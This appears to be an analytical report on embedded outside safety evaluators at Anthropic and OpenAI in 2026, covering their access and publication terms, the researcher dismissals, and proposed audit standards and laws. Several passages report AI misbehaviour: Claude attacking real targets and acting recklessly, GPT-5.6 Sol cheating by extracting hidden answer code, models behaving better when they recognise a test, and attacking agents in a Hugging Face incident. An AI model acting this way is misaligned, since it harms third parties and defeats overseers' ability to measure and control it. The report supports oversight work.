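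Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it said Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Claude had also been reckless. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said about them. Anthropic's own analysis led to this correction. METR's contribution will be easier to judge than in the OpenAI case, because Anthropic has already published its detailed account.

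METR does not appear to have published any findings yet. The eight weeks after the announcement ended in early November, and METR's list of updates showed no report on the incidents as of 23 November. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits the Hugging Face report. METR's November report on Anthropic's research was a separate project, according to The Indian Express.

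## Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI since September 2026

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a more permanent arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside his company with access close to an employee's. Reuters reports that he wanted them to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic. Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

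By mid-November both companies had agreed terms with outside teams. Anthropic's terms for METR came fairly close to the promise, while OpenAI's fell well short.

### What embedding adds

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra but got four. According to the evaluators' industry standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

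More time would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by poisoning the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where the model runs, and a test of the model alone can't reveal that. Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this argument. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument. Most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, so a check just before release would have come too late.

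In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handles long software tasks, and caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. METR was working from outside OpenAI, and an embedded evaluator could also have searched the training records for similar behaviour and asked the people who ran the training whether they had noticed it.

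Evaluators inside a company have more evidence, but the science they use to interpret it is still young. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

### Accenture and Faculty

In mid-September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly. It adds that the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and have a joint business group. NPR reports that the partnership is meant to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools.

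Accenture thus has a commercial interest in the success of the models whose safety Faculty will examine. Other evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. When NPR asked about this, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention the conflict.

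The auditors in Gujarat risked losing an audit fee if they displeased a plant. Accenture could lose its fee and also damage a sales partnership with Anthropic that may be worth much more. But Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive a quarrel with Anthropic more easily than a small firm with one big customer. It also has money to spend. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, far more than the donations METR announced in August.

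A ban on commercial ties would still leave social ones. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. Kwak would expect cultural capture to happen through these ties. The whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably crossed paths with the people under review.

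### The negotiations over publication

Before the pledges, developers usually had final approval over what assessors published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval for any publication, and everything they learned by testing an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. One excerpt made the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor could not freely explain the limits it had worked under. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy and never made payment depend on the results. Similar terms still applied in June 2026, when METR told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

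Amodei and Altman had promised something different, but their companies were slow to put it in a contract. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

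Both proposals would protect secrets but could weaken the assessment. Employees may say less when a colleague is watching. An evaluator who can work at only one company at a time will find it harder to compare companies and has more to lose if that company ends the arrangement.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it said it reserved the right to approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

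These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters' sources said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a veto over some evaluators. OpenAI could still control much of a report without approving the full text, because most of what an embedded evaluator learns can be confidential. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

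According to one of the sources, Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October, at least with some evaluators. The evaluators' open letter and public anger over the summer's incidents may have contributed. Bad press from the Reuters story can't explain the change, because the story came out the following week.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (Reuters). It was also encouraging its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article.

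METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

Customer data, legally privileged documents and the models' architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend. The third is harder to defend because architecture can affect whether a model reasons in words that monitors can read. METR could probably learn some of this from the model's outputs, but it could not check the design itself.

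The terms may also allow redactions beyond those listed, since CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes them as covering areas "such as" customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, begun before these terms existed, lost most of its best evidence because Anthropic considered it commercially sensitive. If the new terms allow cuts for that reason, METR will be free to complain about them, but readers will still not see the evidence.

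METR's terms are the best of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Their findings, with redactions they can dispute in public | None so far |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

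Reuters does not place Faculty in a tier, but it reports that Anthropic's partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty, which Anthropic had introduced a month earlier as its first embedded evaluator, therefore had less access than METR. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

The first tier gives Anthropic a full veto, so a favourable report from an evaluator in that tier deserves less trust. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a new partner can keep secrets, but it could also tempt SecureBio to go easy on the company it is reviewing. Italian accountants who hoped the mayor would give them a second term faced a similar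 temptation.

### Bank examiners and a team of six

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the work of resident bank examiners. Both involve daily contact with staff and the chance to question them about something that happened the day before. But unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its examiners and can decide not to continue the arrangement, and METR cannot compel answers or order changes.

Unlike the examiners, METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, subject to redactions. Segarra's finding about Goldman Sachs became public only because the New York Fed fired her and she sued. Publicity could partly make up for METR's lack of legal power if customers, investors or governments act on what they read.

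Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the comparison with bank examiners to criticise Anthropic's arrangement. He told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, but he still preferred the arrangement to nothing. John Strand, who owns another security company, was much more enthusiastic and called it "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for".

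METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, six people working 46 weeks a year could complete roughly ten similar studies annually. That is enough to examine the most important claims in a risk report, but not to follow everything the company does.

Whether they would catch a particular problem depends on how common it is. If 1% of transcripts show serious misbehaviour, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

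1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Anthropic's own incidents were far rarer. It found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 300 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Even sixty people could not read that many transcripts, so a larger team would not help much. The six will have to use AI models for most of the reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did, or rely on employees to tell them where to look.

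### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Both men say OpenAI gave their contact with outsiders as the reason for firing them. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). OpenAI told Balesni that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

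Korbak does not believe the explanation he received. He thinks the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. All three signed a letter asking the company's safety leadership to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between those researchers and its own staff. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR.

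OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). On 9 October its research leaders said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the same statement, they said that OpenAI agreed with the letter about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors (reprinted in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

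The Journal's sources also said the dispute concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation, so both sides seem to agree that these contacts played some part. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether OpenAI had another motive. OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was. Companies often keep such matters private, and OpenAI may have had good grounds, but outsiders cannot tell.

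### Why assessors need staff who will talk

The dismissals could weaken later assessments even if OpenAI was right. An assessor can only request records that it knows or suspects exist. Employees know which monitor broke last month, which test a team dropped because the results looked bad, and which sentence in a risk report people argued over. Few of them will volunteer this if they think they could be fired for it.

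Suppose 20 employees know about a problem, and each independently has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The assessor then has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance of mentioning it to 2%, the assessor's chance of hearing about it drops to 33%, even if no employee lies and the company withholds no documents.

Wang wrote that everyone still at OpenAI learned from the dismissals that they could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups. She has a grievance, so her reading of her former colleagues' mood needs some caution. But OpenAI did not explain where Korbak's job ended and a breach of policy began, so a cautious employee would probably avoid anything close to a breach. A clear written rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would help more than general encouragement to be open.

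### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside those models). At about the same time, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Outside approval was therefore clearly useful to OpenAI.

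Each assessor has a different task, and METR's is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR will set its own priorities within the run and can question versions of the model saved at different stages. OpenAI also intends to have METR retest its monitoring system. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.

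Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent check.

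#### Transluce

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation in its models. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

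Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff will see at least one of them. This restriction removes much of the benefit embedding should bring, because the danger inside the company comes largely from unreleased models, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

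Two other terms could have been worse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge the gaps. The full, unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some authority over the company will see all the evidence. Reuters' account of Anthropic's terms mentions nothing similar.

#### Apollo Research

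Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to work under what its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not just because it is unflattering (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but may speak only to those OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the example with 20 employees, approving only four would reduce the chance of hearing about the problem from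 88% to 34%, even if nobody were afraid.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI, and if OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could only say that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited the conclusions. The rule sensibly guards against publishing a casual remark that turns out to be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

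#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in the text reposted by Head Topics that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list.

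Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose four good assessors and deserves some credit for inviting them voluntarily. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord, which calls only for independent assessment, and did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge. OpenAI may have quietly lowered its target, or it may just as well want to start small. Its agreement with Transluce does include plans for a second assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

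### Results by December 2026

Neither company's embedded evaluators appear to have published any findings from the new arrangements by early December. METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models comes closest, but work on it began a month before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic described it as separate. Anthropic still had a veto over METR's review of 20 October, although it had announced the end of its veto five days earlier. Transluce was not due to start until December, and Apollo had published neither of the two reports it had promised.

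The first sign of how the terms work in practice is a complaint from Apollo, which had initially called its pilot an ambitious first step. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The short article includes no reply from OpenAI to that charge, so it's hard to say whether OpenAI narrowed the agreement or the two sides had understood it differently. Still, Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work in public, and it used that right less than three weeks after the announcement.

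## Independence rules proposed in standards and required by law

Apollo and OpenAI could disagree about what makes an embedded assessment credible partly because no authority had defined such an assessment. By the end of 2026, researchers, evaluators and developers had all proposed how outside assessment should work, Illinois had passed a law requiring audits, and the European Union had a code of practice that covered outside evaluation. Nobody has to follow the most detailed of these texts, and the binding ones let developers decide much of the detail.

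### Who wrote the proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes the most far-reaching rules. Its corresponding author, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI and that same month launched AVERI, an organisation that works on such audits, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Evaluators published a shorter standard, AEF-1, in 2025. The developers' association, Frontier Model Forum (2025), described its members' practices in August of that year. In September 2026 evaluators set out minimum conditions in their open letter. Reuters says more than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. METR published its own conditions on 14 October.

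The people who would carry out the assessments wrote many of these rules. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four assessors that OpenAI later chose, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. METR also contributed to AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page. They know from experience which restrictions ruin an assessment. They would also gain if assessments became compulsory, and strict accreditation could keep newcomers out, which is how Stigler expected established businesses to use regulation. There is no sign that evaluators have tried this, but the possibility is a good reason for someone else to approve the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself calls for the government to have the final say on auditing standards.

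### Choosing and paying the assessor

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that terms of engagement be standardised so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper would limit how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one client, and bar lead auditors from holding equity directly in a company they audit. AEF-1 also calls for evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest.

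Disclosure is the easiest of these rules to follow and probably the weakest. Readers who learn that an auditor has a sales partnership with its client will trust the report less, but they can't tell how much less to trust it, and disclosure doesn't change the auditor's incentives.

Limiting the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one client changes the auditor's incentives, but it also favours large consulting firms over specialists. If the limit were 20%, a firm that audits only frontier developers would need at least five of them as clients, and there are few such developers. A large consulting firm could meet the limit easily because most of its income comes from other industries, but large consulting firms are also the most likely to sell the developers' products.

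Anthropic has published four requirements for its evaluators, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists: deep expertise, real independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Independence means owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic seems to interpret this requirement generously, since it counts Accenture, its business partner, among its evaluators.

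Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to supply the first money. Assessors would no longer depend on a single client's fee, but they might depend on the whole industry if the developers' association also decided who received grants. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, the plants had no say over the pool or who got the work.

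Illinois has taken the opposite approach. SB 315, signed by Governor JB Pritzker on 6 July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. Because the developer commissions the audit, it presumably chooses and pays the auditor, much as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The Illinois law does at least make part of the auditor's work public, and a frontier developer's auditor will attract far more scrutiny than a textile factory's. But a published summary lets outsiders check only that an audit took place and what it broadly concluded.

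### How much the assessor can see

AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, information and time. Neither phrase tells a developer what to hand over. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to fill the gap with three levels:

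1. At the first level, evaluators have "black-box" access and minimal information. They can put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning.
2. At the second, they have "grey-box" access and substantial information. They also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
3. At the third, they have "white-box" access and comprehensive information. They can examine all of the model's internal activity and train it further themselves.

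The differences in access matter because a model's answers may not reveal what it can do. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to, and an evaluator who can train the model further can try to remove the refusal and find out. An evaluator with only black-box access might mistake the refusal for inability.

Time varies just as widely, from no access before release to more than 20 business days, as Charnock and colleagues found.

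Under the EU code, appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to their first, second and third levels of access. On their reading, a developer could follow "best practice", the least demanding of the three, by letting evaluators type questions into the model. They recommend this level only for minor updates and low-risk models. They would reserve the third mainly for big jumps in capability or cases where the decision to deploy depends on the results. The European Commission could interpret the code more strictly.

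*Frontier AI Auditing* also has numbered levels, but they measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the first of its four levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The paper considered this the peak of existing practice. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper says the top two levels are not yet feasible, and recommends the first as a baseline and the second as the near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's position inside Anthropic looks closer to the second level than to the first, though six people cannot cover the whole company.

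None of these technical levels helps much if the assessor can't talk to staff. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's October conditions include private staff interviews. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo a month later falls short of that, because OpenAI approves each employee Apollo may speak to.

### Which question the assessment answers

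Outside assessors with the same access can do very different jobs, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three. In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider checks the developer's own work by repeating tests, reviewing their design or examining how the developer reasoned from the results to its conclusion. In a robustness assessment, the outsider applies its own methods or attacks the model's safeguards as a criminal might. In a supplementary assessment, the outsider gives the developer expertise or extra staff.

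METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were mainly confirmatory, since METR examined whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound. METR's exercises against the companies' monitoring systems tested robustness. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mostly supplementary. The Forum's report acknowledges that reviewing documents has limits. Documents describe how a safeguard should work, and a reviewer who only reads them can't see whether it works that way.

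The Forum lets developers choose among these jobs. Developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and presumably decide for themselves which times and depths those are. A developer could therefore ask for a review of its strongest argument but not its weakest.

Illinois requires compliance audits, which check whether a company did what it was supposed to do. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would instead have outside experts judge whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026) that supports the bill. A company that promises little and keeps its promises would pass a compliance audit but could fail the federal review.

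### What the assessor can publish

The evaluators' open letter demands independent control of findings. METR's conditions add timely publication and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Timely publication matters because developers replace their models so often that a report delayed by six months may describe a model nobody uses any more.

OpenAI's stated position is close to this. In September it said that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that assessors should control their findings, while companies protect sensitive information. The disagreement is mostly over how much information counts as sensitive.

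Developers have three main arguments for a right to redact. Published details could help competitors, as could details that evaluators remember when they work for other companies. Some details, such as how to get past a safeguard, would help criminals. And if developers could not redact anything, they would show evaluators less. The third argument is the strongest, because it holds even if one cares only about informing the public. For example, Anthropic let METR read a private report, and without it METR would not have learned that the public report understated Anthropic's acceleration.

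Critics can accept all this and still object, because a company's secrets and the evidence about its risks are often the same facts. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the problem with sets. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs to learn from the owner. There is a conflict whenever the two overlap:

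P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅

The evaluator also has secrets, P<sub>E</sub>, and the owner may want information from the evaluator, R<sub>M</sub>. If the two overlap too, the problem is mutual. For example, an evaluator may need to know how a company trained its model, while the company asks to check the evaluator's test questions. If the company gets them, the model might be trained on them, which would make the test worthless.

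A redaction right resolves the first conflict for the evaluator, who sees the evidence, but not for the public, who still don't see it. How much the public learns then depends largely on which categories of information the company can remove. Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", according to a summary by UK AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. It would withhold, for example, data on weapons and hacking and methods for getting round a model's safeguards, because publishing these could help people misuse models or could spoil future tests. None of its examples is a trade secret, but a government institute has no competitors, so it needs a shorter list than a company does.

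*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a redacted version of the audit report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would still have to take some conclusions on trust, but someone with power over the company would have seen the evidence. A regulator is a more useful reader than the board, because the board also has a duty to protect the company's commercial interests.

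### Protecting the people who talk

The open letter also asks for protection from retaliation. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers soon afterwards made the demand look more urgent.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to a manager with the power to act on it. An employee who tells a visiting assessor about a broken monitor is reporting something less serious, and the law doesn't list assessors among the people employees can safely tell. A clause in the assessment contract could protect such conversations more simply.

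Outside researchers can face retaliation too. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that independent evaluation lacks legal protection, and that many researchers therefore either don't report the flaws they find or report them to only one of the affected developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a legal "safe harbour" for good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established practice. The condition is sensible because without it someone stealing a model could claim to be auditing it.

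### Who can make a developer comply

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures. The one-page accord does not explain how the reviews should work. Trump called it "morally binding", but it names no means of enforcement, as TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* points out. A developer could hire a friendly consultant for a week and claim to have honoured it. The accord's main value is probably that companies have publicly agreed that outside evaluation is necessary, which makes it harder for them to refuse it altogether. OpenAI has already cited the accord when announcing its assessors.

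The EU code is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which provides for fines. The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator, or if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to supervising auditors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also accept complaints about their conduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. This defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but if a certifier was lenient, someone harmed by a badly checked model could have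 found it harder to win compensation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The proposed body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also suggests requiring audits in government purchasing, which could put pressure on developers before any general law does.

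The table sets the main proposals beside the official texts.

| Rule | Researchers' and assessors' proposals | Official texts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Standard terms that stop companies shopping for lenient auditors (*Frontier AI Auditing*) | Illinois: the developer commissions the auditor; FRONTIER Act (proposed): experts from outside the companies |
| Payment | Disclosure and limits on revenue from one client (*Frontier AI Auditing*); a common fund (Tech Policy Press) | Illinois: presumably the developer |
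| Access | Three levels (Charnock and colleagues); private staff interviews (METR's conditions) | EU code: "appropriate" access, information and time |
| Publication | Assessors control findings (open letter) and disclose redactions (METR's conditions) | Illinois: published summaries |
| Protection of staff | No retaliation (open letter) | California's SB 53: covers reports to authorities and some managers |
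| Enforcement | A body that can revoke accreditation (*Frontier AI Auditing*) | Illinois: a legal duty from 2028; EU: fines under the AI Act; White House accord: none |

### What the rules cost

#### Leaks

Deeper access gives an assessor more to lose or steal. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities visible at the second level of access can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could also use it in a cyberattack.

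The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. If each person had an independent 1% chance a year of leaking something important, a team of six would have about a 6% chance of at least one leak a year, and a team of sixty about 45%. The 1% figure is invented, but the growth in risk explains why a developer might accept a small embedded team and refuse a large one.

Assessors can reduce the risk. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions also prevent excluded colleagues from spotting mistakes in the evidence.

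The danger is real. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of the remaining risk with measures common in other industries, such as reading rooms on the premises, temporary accounts and records of which files each visitor opened. These measures take staff time, as does negotiating every assessment from scratch.

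#### Too few assessors

The Frontier Model Forum observes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse at first, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them. Brundage himself came from OpenAI. A long cooling-off period would exclude such people while their knowledge is most current.

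The best remedy is to train more assessors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, has published guidance for new third-party evaluators, but it covers only automated tests. Those are probably the easiest part of the job to teach. Learning to judge whether a long risk report makes a sound argument takes much longer. Illinois's revenue threshold will also limit demand for auditors, but it exempts any developer that has built a dangerous model and still has little revenue.

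For the next few years, then, independence rules may have to allow some past employment. A current financial interest is harder to justify, since an assessor can give up shares without losing any expertise.

#### Checklists

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". A legal duty makes this more likely because it gives both the auditor and the company a reason to prefer a fixed list to an open-ended search for problems. An auditor who follows the list can defend the work in court, and the company knows in advance what it must produce.

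Checklists make audits cheaper and easier to compare, and they make it harder for an auditor to skip an embarrassing item. But they work best for known hazards. Apollo Research (2026) points out that AI agents choose their own strategies for reaching a goal, which makes their behaviour unusually hard to predict. For example, a sensible checklist written in 2025 would not have included the possibility that 1,200 isolated agents could set up a message board.

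*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors set their own criteria and adjust the scope when problems come up. It also proposes that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. For example, an audit might find that a model is safe to use inside the company as long as a particular monitor is running. The paper estimates that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so an annual audit like the one in Illinois will be out of date for most of the year unless there are other checks between audits.

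### Should a public body choose?

Most critics of the current system object mainly to developers choosing their own reviewers. Rumman Chowdhury complained in a keynote, reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. In October, scientists from 34 countries said voluntary commitments were insufficient and called for a new institution to set safety standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public.

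Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, refused to sign. He argued that the recent incidents came mainly from engineering errors and were not signs of an existential threat. He may be right about the cause, but safety inspectors in most industries spend their time looking for engineering errors. His argument is therefore a better reason to doubt the scientists' more drastic demands than to reject inspection.

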